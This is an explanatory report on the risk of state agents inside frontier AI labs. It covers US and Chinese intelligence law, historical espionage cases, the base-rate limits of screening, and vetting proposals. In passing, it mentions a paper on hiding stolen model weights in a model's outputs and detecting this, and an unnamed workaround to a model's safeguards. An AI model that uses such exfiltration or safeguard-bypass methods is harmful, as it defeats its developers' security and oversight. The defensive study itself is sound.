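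The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had still not decided two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

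The dispute is also some evidence of Anthropic's independence. The company refused a demand from its own government, accepted the loss of business and went to court. Having a former deputy director of the CIA on its advisory council did not protect it. If the government had hidden influence over Anthropic's leaders in early 2026, it was not enough to change their decision on a question that mattered a great deal to the Pentagon. The dispute does not rule out an employee who only reported the company's plans to an agency.

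### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI. Clayton leads a new task force that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, which makes the report due in early February 2027.

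The other members come mostly from outside intelligence. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton is a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator who had been in the intelligence job for only two months.

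Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. Nothing published about it suggests that it will collect intelligence on the labs. But it gives Clayton, who oversees the CIA and the NSA, a reason to talk to lab executives about almost anything, including jobs, regulation and release plans. Because he is both a policy adviser and an intelligence chief, executives may not know in which role he will use what they tell him.

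### What the law allows in secret

The main rules on secret intelligence work inside the United States come from *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended. These rules are looser than Harris and Harris implied when they wrote that national security agencies do not spy on American companies. Two sections of the order matter most for a lab.

Under Section 2.7, an intelligence agency may contract with private companies and "need not reveal the sponsorship" if it has an authorised intelligence purpose. It could buy a lab's services through another firm, and the lab might never learn who the real customer was. Universities have more protection, because an agency may contract with one only if appropriate university officials consent. The 1967 ban on covert funding also treated universities differently from companies.

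Under Section 2.9, no one may join or take part in an American organisation on behalf of an intelligence agency without disclosing the tie to "appropriate officials of the organization". An agency can make an exception only under procedures the Attorney General has approved, and only if the agency's head, or someone the head designates, decides that the secret participation is essential to a lawful purpose.

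The rule is stricter when the aim is to influence the organisation or its members. Agencies may not secretly participate for that purpose, with two exceptions. The FBI may do so as part of a lawful investigation, and any agency may do so if the organisation consists mainly of people who are not "United States persons" and the agency reasonably believes the organisation is acting for a foreign power. The second exception is unlikely to fit an American lab, even one with many foreign-born researchers, because permanent residents count as United States persons and the lab would also have to be working for a foreign state.

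| Arrangement at an American lab | Position under the order |
|---|---|
| An officer joins, and an appropriate official of the lab knows | Allowed; the tie counts as disclosed |
| An officer joins to gather information, and nobody at the lab knows | Allowed only under approved procedures and if essential to a lawful purpose |
| An officer joins secretly to influence the lab's decisions | Forbidden, except for the FBI in a lawful investigation |
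| A former officer joins for the sake of his own career | Outside section 2.9, because he does not act for an agency |
| An agency buys the lab's services through another company | Allowed for an authorised intelligence purpose |

The first of these arrangements may matter most. The order does not define "appropriate officials" or require anyone to tell the board, the staff or the public. If a lab's head of security or chief executive counts as an appropriate official, an agency could satisfy section 2.9 by telling that one person. Crypto AG's owners placed Kjell-Ove Widman at the company in much the same way. The chief executive knew about it, but the engineers did not.

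Other sections of the order limit what an agency can do once it has someone inside. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence within the United States in order to learn about the domestic activities of United States persons, which include most American companies. So the CIA could not use its foreign intelligence role to find out when OpenAI planned to release a model. Looking for Chinese agents among OpenAI's staff would be counterintelligence, which the order treats separately. Agencies also may not ask others to do what the order forbids them to do.

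The FBI has much more freedom. Section 2.9 of the order makes an exception for it, and the order also does not restrict authorised law enforcement. An FBI informant in a criminal investigation of trade-secret theft at a lab would therefore come under the bureau's own rules and ordinary criminal law.

The order also lets an agency collect information "with the consent of the person concerned", so if an executive tells an old friend at the CIA about his own plans, neither of them breaks it. It is less clear whose consent counts when an engineer describes the company's plans without permission. He might be breaking his contract, and a court might have to decide whether he disclosed a trade secret.

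The government mostly enforces the order internally. The Attorney General approves the procedures, and the intelligence committees of Congress receive any new ones. The order gives a lab no right to learn that someone on its staff worked for an agency. Outsiders can sometimes read the procedures, though their release may take years. The CIA's *Procedures Relating to Undisclosed Participation in Domestic Organizations* (1979), written under an earlier order, carry a release date of December 2006. The president can amend the order without a vote in Congress.

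### Would the government need hidden staff?

The government has so many open ways to get information from labs and put pressure on them that secret ones can look pointless. It can test new models, offer contracts and withdraw them, and summon chief executives to the White House. In June 2026 an export-control letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. Courts can order companies to hand over information and keep quiet about it. An undercover officer would add a little to this, but at considerable risk, because exposure could drive away researchers and foreign customers and would give the lab a strong legal complaint.

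Much of this is right, especially about technical information. If the NSA wants to know whether a new model can break into a power grid, it will learn more from testing the model for a month than from an engineer's private account.

But nearly everything the government learns openly passes through the lab's management, which decides what to submit and whom to send to meetings. Managers may want to hide a security failure or plans to refuse a government request. When OpenAI's executives kept the 2023 messaging breach from the FBI, a source on the staff could have told the bureau and let it judge for itself. The former researcher who told Harris and Harris how little the government knew described this kind of gap, but that was before the new review began.

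Open pressure also leaves a record that others can challenge. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic led to two lawsuits, a published dissent and months of press coverage. If a friend had instead asked a senior manager to argue for the Pentagon's position in internal meetings, and the manager had done so, there would have been nothing to challenge in court. The order forbids an agency from secretly placing someone for that purpose, but it is much harder to apply to a manager who acts out of conviction after a private conversation.

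Earlier governments used secret means even where they had open ones. The CIA secretly funded the National Student Association, since open funding would have defeated its purpose. The FBI worked secretly inside wartime defence plants even though their owners depended on government orders, as the owners might have told it only what they wanted it to hear.

The same test suggests three reasons an agency might want a hidden tie to a lab. It might distrust the lab's leaders, it might want a decision that staff would resist if they knew who had asked for it, or it might want foreign users to keep trusting a product it had arranged to exploit, as happened with Crypto's machines. Only the first clearly calls for a person whom nobody at the lab knows about. For the other two, a cooperative executive working under his own name in his existing job would be more useful than an undercover engineer.

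An informal channel at the top of an American lab is therefore more likely than a secretly placed officer. It costs less, carries less legal risk and can develop from contacts that Memorandum 11 now encourages. There is no public evidence that any lab has such a channel for purposes its board would object to. A lab's open contacts with the government would not reveal one either, because a security chief who speaks to the FBI every week about foreign spies would have the same calendar even if they sometimes discussed matters the board would object to.

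### Chinese labs and the state

The Chinese state has less need to hide its requests. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. It also allows intelligence agencies to ask them for help. Lawyers outside China disagree about how far the duty reaches, since the law also requires agencies to respect people's rights. But a Chinese lab that received an improper request could hardly sue the defence ministry in an independent court, as Anthropic did in the United States.

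The Communist Party also has a recognised place inside Chinese companies. Its rules call for a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. The influence of these organisations varies. In one private company they may mostly run study sessions, while in another the party secretary is also a senior manager. The party has about 100 million members, and membership does not make someone at a Chinese lab an intelligence agent, just as having worked for the FBI does not make someone at an American lab one.

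The Chinese state has reportedly restricted travel too. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had to hand in their passports. Such limits give the state leverage over staff, but they also defend against foreign recruitment. China has reason to want that defence, since under Memorandum 11 the US Director of National Intelligence must give priority to collecting intelligence on foreign AI technologies.

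## How infiltrators were found, and what screening can catch

The table shows how long each of the main cases lasted and how it was discovered. It includes two people who may never have worked for a state. A judge acquitted Linwei Ding of economic espionage. Abdulrahman Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to making illegal recordings and is not charged with working for Saudi Arabia.

| Case | Route in | Time active | What exposed it | Who found it |
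|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, atomic bomb | Volunteered from inside | Over 7 years | Decrypted Soviet cables | State |
| Theodore Hall, atomic bomb | Volunteered from inside | At least 7 months | A decrypted Soviet cable | State |
| David Greenglass, atomic bomb | Recruitment in place | About a year | Information from a courier | State |
| FBI informants, Socialist Workers Party | Placement and recruitment in place | 10 years in one case | The party's lawsuit | The party, through a court |
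| Mark Kennedy, environmental movement | Placement under a false name | About 7 years | A passport in his real name | His girlfriend, by chance |
| CIA and the National Student Association | Secret funding; some leaders knew | About 15 years | The president told a fundraiser | An insider and journalists |
| CIA, BND and Crypto AG | Secret purchase | 48 years | Leaked internal histories | Journalists |
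| Ahmad Abouammo and, allegedly, Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Recruitment in place | About a year between them | A warning to the company | Not public |
| Linwei Ding, Google | His own initiative | Nearly a year of copying | An internal inquiry | Employer |
| North Korean engineer, KnowBe4 | Placement under a false identity | 25 minutes from the first alert | Malware on his laptop | Employer |
| "Andrew M.", several US companies | Placement under a false identity | About a year | An FBI search | State |
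| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (charged) | Hired under his own name | About a month, prosecutors say | A recorder behind a television | Employer |

No check before hiring exposed any of these people. Governments found four of them through codebreaking, a courier's information and a search, none of which a company can do for itself. Employers found three, each time through concrete evidence such as malware, copied files or a recorder. No employer in the table caught someone who had only passed on information by talking. Leaders who knew about the two longest operations, at the student association and Crypto, protected them.

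### What the table leaves out

Such a table can include only discovered cases. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish argued that victims never detect most hacking by states. His evidence was that most targets named in leaked NSA records have never appeared in public disclosures. That comparison probably overstates the problem, since some attacks on listed targets fail and some victims detect an attack but don't disclose it. Human agents may be even harder to count, because few of the agencies that employ them have had comparable lists leaked.

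The table also leaves out the successes of checks before hiring, because an impostor who is turned away never becomes an infiltrator. Nisos turned away a suspected North Korean applicant, and Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities. Nobody has published a count of such refusals, so the table shows that some agents get past hiring checks but not how many the checks keep out.

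The Socialist Workers Party case best corrects for the first bias, because the court obtained a total that included informants nobody had caught. The party had identified only seven of the about 300 informants among its members. If historians had known only about those seven, they would have thought the infiltration was small and the party was fairly good at spotting it.

### The chance that a lab has at least one agent

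A rough calculation shows what someone has to assume in order to believe that a lab contains an agent. Suppose that each employee has the same small probability *p* of being one, and that the employees are independent of each other. The chance that a particular employee is not an agent is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of *n* employees is an agent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a lab with 5,000 staff, this gives:

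| Chance that any one employee is an agent | Average number of agents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 99% |

The result depends almost entirely on *p*, the base rate, which nobody has measured for AI labs. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the Manhattan Project's staff were Soviet agents. If the rate at a lab were a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000, the lab would be somewhat more likely to have no agent than to have one.

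Every lab is likely to contain an agent only if the rate is higher. With five labs of this size and a rate of 1 in 5,000, each lab has a 63 per cent chance of containing an agent, but the chance that all five do is only about 10 per cent. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that all five do is about 97 per cent. So the claim that China has penetrated every American lab, if it means human agents, assumes roughly the highest rate that the Manhattan Project figure allows.

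Whether one employee is an agent can also depend on whether another is. Greenglass's brother-in-law recruited him, and Abouammo introduced Alzabarah to his Saudi contact. If agents always came in pairs, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still give an average of half an agent per lab, but the chance that a lab had at least one would fall from 39 to 22 per cent. A service that already has a good source might also decide not to risk a second.

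Even at the highest rate in the table, 4,995 of the 5,000 employees would be loyal. A lab can therefore be nearly certain it has an agent without good reason to suspect any particular person.

### Why a fairly accurate test accuses so many loyal people

Any screening test has to pick out the few agents without accusing too many loyal employees. The best-known worked example is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of polygraphs, which record heart rate and other physical responses while a person answers questions. The example assumes 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten.

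The examiner must decide how deceptive someone has to look before they fail. If the threshold is low enough to catch most of the spies, 8 of the 10 fail, but so do 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If the threshold is high enough to spare nearly all loyal employees, only 39 of them fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. With the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly. A test that passed everyone would classify 99.9 per cent correctly without catching any spies.

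In a lab of 5,000 people with one agent, the first version would flag about 800 loyal people and still have a one-in-five chance of missing the agent.

The example overstates how well polygraph screening is likely to work. The council thought the polygraph was almost certainly less accurate in screening than in the studies, where examiners mostly asked about a specific incident such as a mock theft. An employee asked whether he has ever revealed a secret may not know what counts. Anxiety can look like deception, and there is some evidence that truthful people who know they are under suspicion respond much as liars do. The council also worried that trained spies could learn to beat the test.

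The National Research Council concluded that federal agencies should not rely on polygraphs to screen employees, although the tests may deter some people and lead others to confess. Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they usually have a more accurate one for patients who test positive. Agencies have no such follow-up to the polygraph, so they would have to either investigate everyone who failed or, in the council's words, "stall or sacrifice the careers" of many loyal employees.

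One partial remedy is to test fewer people. The Energy Department, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the stricter setting in the council's example, that would cut false alarms from about 3,200 to a few hundred. The smaller programme would miss few additional spies if they concentrate in the most sensitive posts, but it would no longer test a clerk or technician whom an intelligence service chose for being inconspicuous.

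The arithmetic applies to any method a lab might use to look for agents. Software that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of loyal staff would produce 50 false alarms in a lab of 5,000. The most useful evidence is therefore behaviour that loyal employees almost never show.

### Checks before hiring

Commercial background checks typically cover criminal records and previous jobs. *AI Security Priorities* points out that they cannot reveal contacts with a foreign intelligence service, or debts that would make someone easy to blackmail. Some of its contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, as the paper discloses, but the cases support this point. A better identity check could have stopped KnowBe4's engineer, and a proper inquiry into Fuchs's politics might have kept him out. No check could have found Abouammo's tie to Saudi Arabia when Twitter hired him, because he did not have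 one yet.

A patient intelligence service can also prepare its agents for screening. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting research methods (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes services that train agents to be strong candidates, sometimes long before choosing the target organisation. Such an agent would have real qualifications and references. According to the report, they would probably remain difficult to detect, and even government-style clearance is an imperfect defence.

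### Access logs

An access log records who opened or copied which file, and when. Once someone is a suspect, logs are very good evidence of what that person did. Finding a suspect from logs alone is harder, because someone has to decide which of millions of ordinary entries to look at. Twitter's logs showed almost exactly which accounts its employees had viewed, yet the company acted only after a warning.

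Companies increasingly use software that learns each employee's usual behaviour and flags changes. This might catch an engineer who suddenly opens thousands of user accounts. It would be less effective against someone whose job already involves reading the files he wants to steal, and it cannot detect what he remembers.

An alert that correctly detects file copying may also have nothing to do with a state. Mint reports that OpenAI and Apple have been fighting in court over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs. xAI has made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI. Where people change employers this often, someone who copies files before resigning is much more likely to be taking them to a new job than to a foreign handler.

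Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list two less obvious measures. Compulsory holidays and changes of duty temporarily put someone else in a person's job, and the replacement may notice irregularities. A "canary trap" plants false information so that, if it turns up elsewhere, the lab can tell where it leaked from. This works only if someone sees the leaked information. A rival company might reveal it in a product, but an intelligence service would keep it secret.

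A lab's AI coding assistant with access to everything may show an employee material from a project he has no permission to see, but it can also keep a record of what he asked. Some of the prosecution's evidence against Alfozan consists of questions he allegedly asked workplace tools about meeting rooms and Saudi visitors, each of which would have looked harmless on its own.

### Searches for listening devices

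A search can find a hidden microphone before anyone suspects a person, as at OpenAI, but it can also miss one for years. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a microphone hidden inside. The device needed no power source of its own because an outside radio signal activated it, and the Americans did not find it until 1952.

A search won't find a recorder that someone takes home each evening. If prosecutors are right about Alfozan, OpenAI searched weeks after the recording began. A search also does nothing about people who attend a meeting and remember what they heard.

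The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how much to spend on this kind of protection. Some with conventional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that measures such as soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential against states. RAND held its workshop in May 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's discovery. That discovery supports the intelligence experts' view insofar as it shows the value of looking behind the television, but it is little help in deciding whether a lab needs walls that block radio signals.

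### Limits on access to model weights

Limits on access mainly make theft harder, but they also make it easier to notice, because someone without permission has to ask for help or break a rule. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the controls at an unnamed lab, which include caps on how much data employees' devices can send out, approval by several people for access to the most sensitive assets, and central monitoring for unusual behaviour. The lab designed these controls to resist criminals and unsophisticated insiders. Its security plan explicitly does not cover states or sophisticated insiders, a group that would include a competent agent.

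*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter rules for labs that want to withstand the most capable states. The draft would keep weights in an enclosed network with no internet connection. Two people would have to approve critical operations, and nobody could be alone in the most sensitive areas. A physical limit on outgoing data would remain even if an attacker defeated every other protection.

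The last measure works because weights are large. If a model filled one terabyte and the connection carried no more than 100 kilobytes a second, copying it would take about 116 days, which gives the lab more time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also aims to slow theft. A thief could hide pieces of the weights in the answers a model produces, so the paper proposes checks on those answers that would make secret copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

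None of this protects an idea that someone could explain in ten minutes. To protect ideas, RAND relies mainly on dividing research into compartments, so that no employee knows everything. An agent in one compartment could then steal only part of the lab's knowledge, but the lab would be no more likely to find him. Researchers would also lose the chance to combine ideas from different projects, which is often how they make progress.

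### Reports by colleagues

People notice things that logs don't record, such as a friend's passport in another name or a president who won't let his fundraiser meet the donors. Several of the cases in the table were discovered this way. Colleagues can also notice unexplained money or a persistent interest in other teams' work.

Colleagues also tend to explain away warning signs. According to prosecutors, an intern at Google used Ding's identification card to make him appear to be in the office. The intern may have thought it was a harmless favour. Crypto's engineers found serious weaknesses in its machines and accepted a vague answer from their boss. In both cases, somebody saw part of the truth, but it did not reach anyone able and willing to act on it.

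RAND's measures include protecting staff who report wrongdoing and, at stricter security levels, requiring staff to report certain relationships. But if agents are rare, most colleagues who seem suspicious will still just be shy, indebted, ambitious or foreign. A lab that encouraged accusations without checking them could punish innocent staff, as the American Communist Party did when it expelled William Albertson.

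### Intelligence from the other side

The most reliable way to find an agent is to learn about him from the service he works for. The Venona decrypts identified spies whom years of vetting and surveillance had missed. An intercepted message that describes a particular agent can avoid the false alarms that come from screening thousands of loyal people.

States can also use stolen records to identify spies. According to Ladish, Chinese hackers took 22 million files from the American government's personnel office, including details collected for security clearances. The CIA kept its files elsewhere, so an American diplomat who should have had a clearance but did not appear in the stolen records might be a CIA officer. The United States had to withdraw some of its people as a result.

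A lab depends on its home government for such information. At the House hearing in July 2026, the former national security advisor H.R. McMaster said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", partly because the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from work on China. Defense One noted that the White House had told agencies to help protect American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research.

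Labs can also warn each other. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. His testimony dealt with cyberattacks and distillation and did not mention insiders. Sharing a suspicion about a named employee would be much more delicate than sharing a software flaw, since it could end an innocent person's career.

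This method also fails when the home government runs the agent, because the agency best placed to expose him has a strong reason to keep quiet.

### What labs tell their staff

OpenAI's training sessions concentrate on outsiders who might approach staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026, in a story Mint carried, that the company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to use privacy screens on public transport. The company also warns them that competitors or states may offer them money, listen to them in cafés or try to seduce them. In one story from the sessions, foreign spies sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia, and when he declined, they sent a red-haired woman and then a young man. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

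Such training addresses a real weakness. AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and parties, and intelligence services use friendly conversation to draw information from people who don't realise anyone is collecting it. Employees who have heard the playground story may notice sooner when a stranger's questions become too specific. They may also be more willing to report an embarrassing approach if the company has told them that such approaches happen.

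It does much less against someone who has already agreed to help, because he attends the same sessions. The labs have not published any evidence of how often staff report approaches, or how many of those reports turn out to be justified. OpenAI also has a security team that works on insider risk, but the company has not said how it chooses whom to examine.

### RAND's five security levels and what followed

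Much of the current discussion uses a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues developed for RAND in 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of security, each by the attackers it should stop. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale from weights to research methods, whose security depends more on people.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's assumed resources | Staff measures added in 2026 |
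|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | None |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Screening of new staff, behaviour monitoring, spot checks |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Reporting of relationships, travel limits, compulsory holidays |
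| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

A lab could truthfully claim to be protected against insider threats at level 3 and still be unprepared for an intelligence agent. The insider described at level 3 is someone like a disgruntled researcher, who has access but few resources. An agent has the same access but also a state's resources, so he belongs with the attackers of levels 4 and 5.

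In early 2024, before RAND published the full report, Ladish guessed that most labs were between levels 2 and 3. His guess was informed by his work on security at Anthropic, which he left in 2022, but the labs have hired many more security staff since he made it. No independent audit has placed every major lab on the scale.

Some companies have used the scale in their security promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as promising measures based on RAND's report once its models become proficient in certain dangerous areas. The measures would make theft extremely difficult for criminals and "eventually" for states. The assessment gave this part of the framework no credit because the developer had set no quantitative standard for judging whether it had succeeded.

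The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to make the highest security level, level 5, something a lab could build. It wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing to the group's draft standard, though neither company necessarily endorses or follows it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice falls short of level 5, and predicts that AI will automate AI research before labs reach that level.

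That timetable looks optimistic. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, estimates that labs could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years. Level 5 would take at least five years and need government help, so labs would reach it in 2031 at the earliest. The draft standard also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for level 5. Walls, encryption and isolated networks mostly take money and time, but nobody has shown that a company can reliably tell a loyal researcher from an agent.

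### Why influence is harder to detect than theft

These defences protect weights, code and research, but an infiltrator can influence a lab's decisions without stealing any of them. In meetings he is invited to, he can recommend releasing a model early, selling it to a certain customer or postponing a safety test. He breaks no access rule, and anyone who reads the minutes will find an opinion that several honest colleagues may share.

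Suppose that 1 in 1,000 employees is an agent, that every agent secretly copies files to a private device, and that only 1 in 10,000 loyal employees does. Someone caught copying files then has about a 91 per cent chance of being an agent. Now suppose that every agent argues for selling more to the military, and that 40 per cent of loyal employees sincerely argue the same. Someone who makes that argument has only about a 1 in 400 chance of being an agent, up from 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, and real copying is often ambiguous too, but a widely held opinion will always be poor evidence that someone is an agent.

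Watching someone for longer doesn't help much. A person who takes a government's side in every discussion may be following orders or may just agree with it. The most effective agent of influence would probably not take its side every time, since he needs his colleagues to trust his judgement. Some people also exert influence without instructions. The former student leaders around the National Student Association did so because they already shared the CIA's aims.

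Even if an investigator can prove that someone gave advice on a government's orders, it may be impossible to tell whether the advice changed anything. An expert could in principle find the flaws in Kjell-Ove Widman's weak cipher designs, but a decision to delay a product by a month leaves no comparable evidence, because the lab might have chosen to delay anyway.

The FBI credited a branch leader in the Socialist Workers Party with suppressing recruitment. Other members could see that the branch attracted few people, but small radical parties often have trouble finding members.

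## Vetting lab staff: proposals and costs

Infiltrators are hard to find once inside a lab, so much of the policy debate is about whom labs should hire and what each employee should be able to access. Some Americans want the government to vet staff in sensitive roles for security clearances. Others would settle for deeper background checks or role-based limits on access, and a few want to exclude certain nationalities. Any of these policies would shut out some loyal people, some far more than others.

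### Clearances and background investigations

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) compares the leading labs to privately owned nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories. He would leave low-risk models unregulated but require staff working on high-risk models to have federal vetting and a clearance, followed by continuous security training.

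Clearance investigators look at a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and talk to people who know them. But with rare exceptions, the US government gives clearances only to citizens. A lab that required clearances would lose most of its foreign researchers, even those who would have passed the investigation. Clearances also failed to stop Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who both held them while spying for Moscow.

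A background investigation that doesn't lead to a security clearance could also cover foreigners. Feith wants the government to help labs vet their staff, looking at conduct and undisclosed affiliations as well as access. Medill reported that proposals at an April 2026 Senate hearing included checks for foreign influence on federal contractors and their employees, and tax credits for companies that pay for counterintelligence.

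Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the law hinders secret background checks. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that an employer who buys an investigative report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons, a former CIA employee whose organisation helps companies resist economic espionage, told the senators that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

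A real agent who read their background report would learn what the lab knew, but an innocent candidate may need a copy to show that the investigator confused them with someone of the same name. Just Security suggests that Congress override California's disclosure rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs, or that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation.

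*AI Security Priorities* includes vetting adapted to AI work among the areas that deserve attention, but its experts did not rank it among the ten most important. They ranked a national policy for deterring theft first and better sharing of threat information second.

### Technology control plans

A technology control plan is a company's written procedure for deciding who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors and chipmakers have used these plans for decades because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

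Just Security proposes that labs match the depth of vetting to the damage a person could do. For most employees, the lab would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities would face questions about travel, business ties and foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a clearance investigation, with continuous checks afterwards.

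Such plans are harder to write for AI labs. At an aerospace company, the controlled information is in files, so a record of who opened them may be enough. But a lab's internal model can produce controlled information that no file contains, so Just Security proposes that labs record what employees ask models and what the models answer.

Even this approach treats nationalities differently. American rules give general exceptions to citizens of partner countries but not to Chinese nationals. A lab may have to apply for a licence for each Chinese employee and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. The policy is to deny such licences for weapons-related information, so a lab might have to keep its Chinese staff out of some safety tests. Questions about foreign contacts also need careful judgement, because almost every immigrant has regular contact with people from home.

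### Senators' demands to exclude or count Chinese nationals

In January 2026 eleven senators asked the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the department's national laboratories. ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reports that about 3,200 Chinese citizens, not counting permanent residents, had received permission to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that Chinese law obliges all citizens to help the intelligence services, that the state intimidates people abroad, and that the department could not properly vet so many applicants. They concluded that only a ban would be reliable. Their letter did not cover AI companies.

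That April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, asking each the same nine questions. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), published by Banks's office, reproduces the text. The senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many of them had privileged access to model weights or closely related assets, and how that number had changed. They also asked which jobs, if any, the company closed to Chinese nationals.

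The senators also asked about vetting and monitoring in general. They asked whether each company thought it could keep its weights safe from China, and whether it would tell the government about a suspected theft. They did not propose a ban, and they asked what help the companies wanted from Congress.

They set a deadline of 26 May, though Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gives it as 20 May. No company appears to have published a reply. On 7 October Banks asked the Pentagon to collect much of the same information from AI developers, including which assets they consider most sensitive and who has access to them, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. The companies may have answered poorly, or Banks may only have wanted the Pentagon to have the answers as well.

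In that letter, Banks cited Linwei Ding's conviction for economic espionage, which the judge had thrown out seven weeks earlier. Two days after Banks sent the letter, the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, who would not have appeared in a count of Chinese nationals.

### Anthropic's foreign staff and the June letter

The strictest proposals would permanently restrict foreign employees' access to models, as the government briefly did at Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities, or Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier.

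The order applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, who lost access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers.

The government's stated worry was about who might use Anthropic's models, not about the company's staff, and nobody publicly accused an employee of anything. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic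 replied that the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it had none. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

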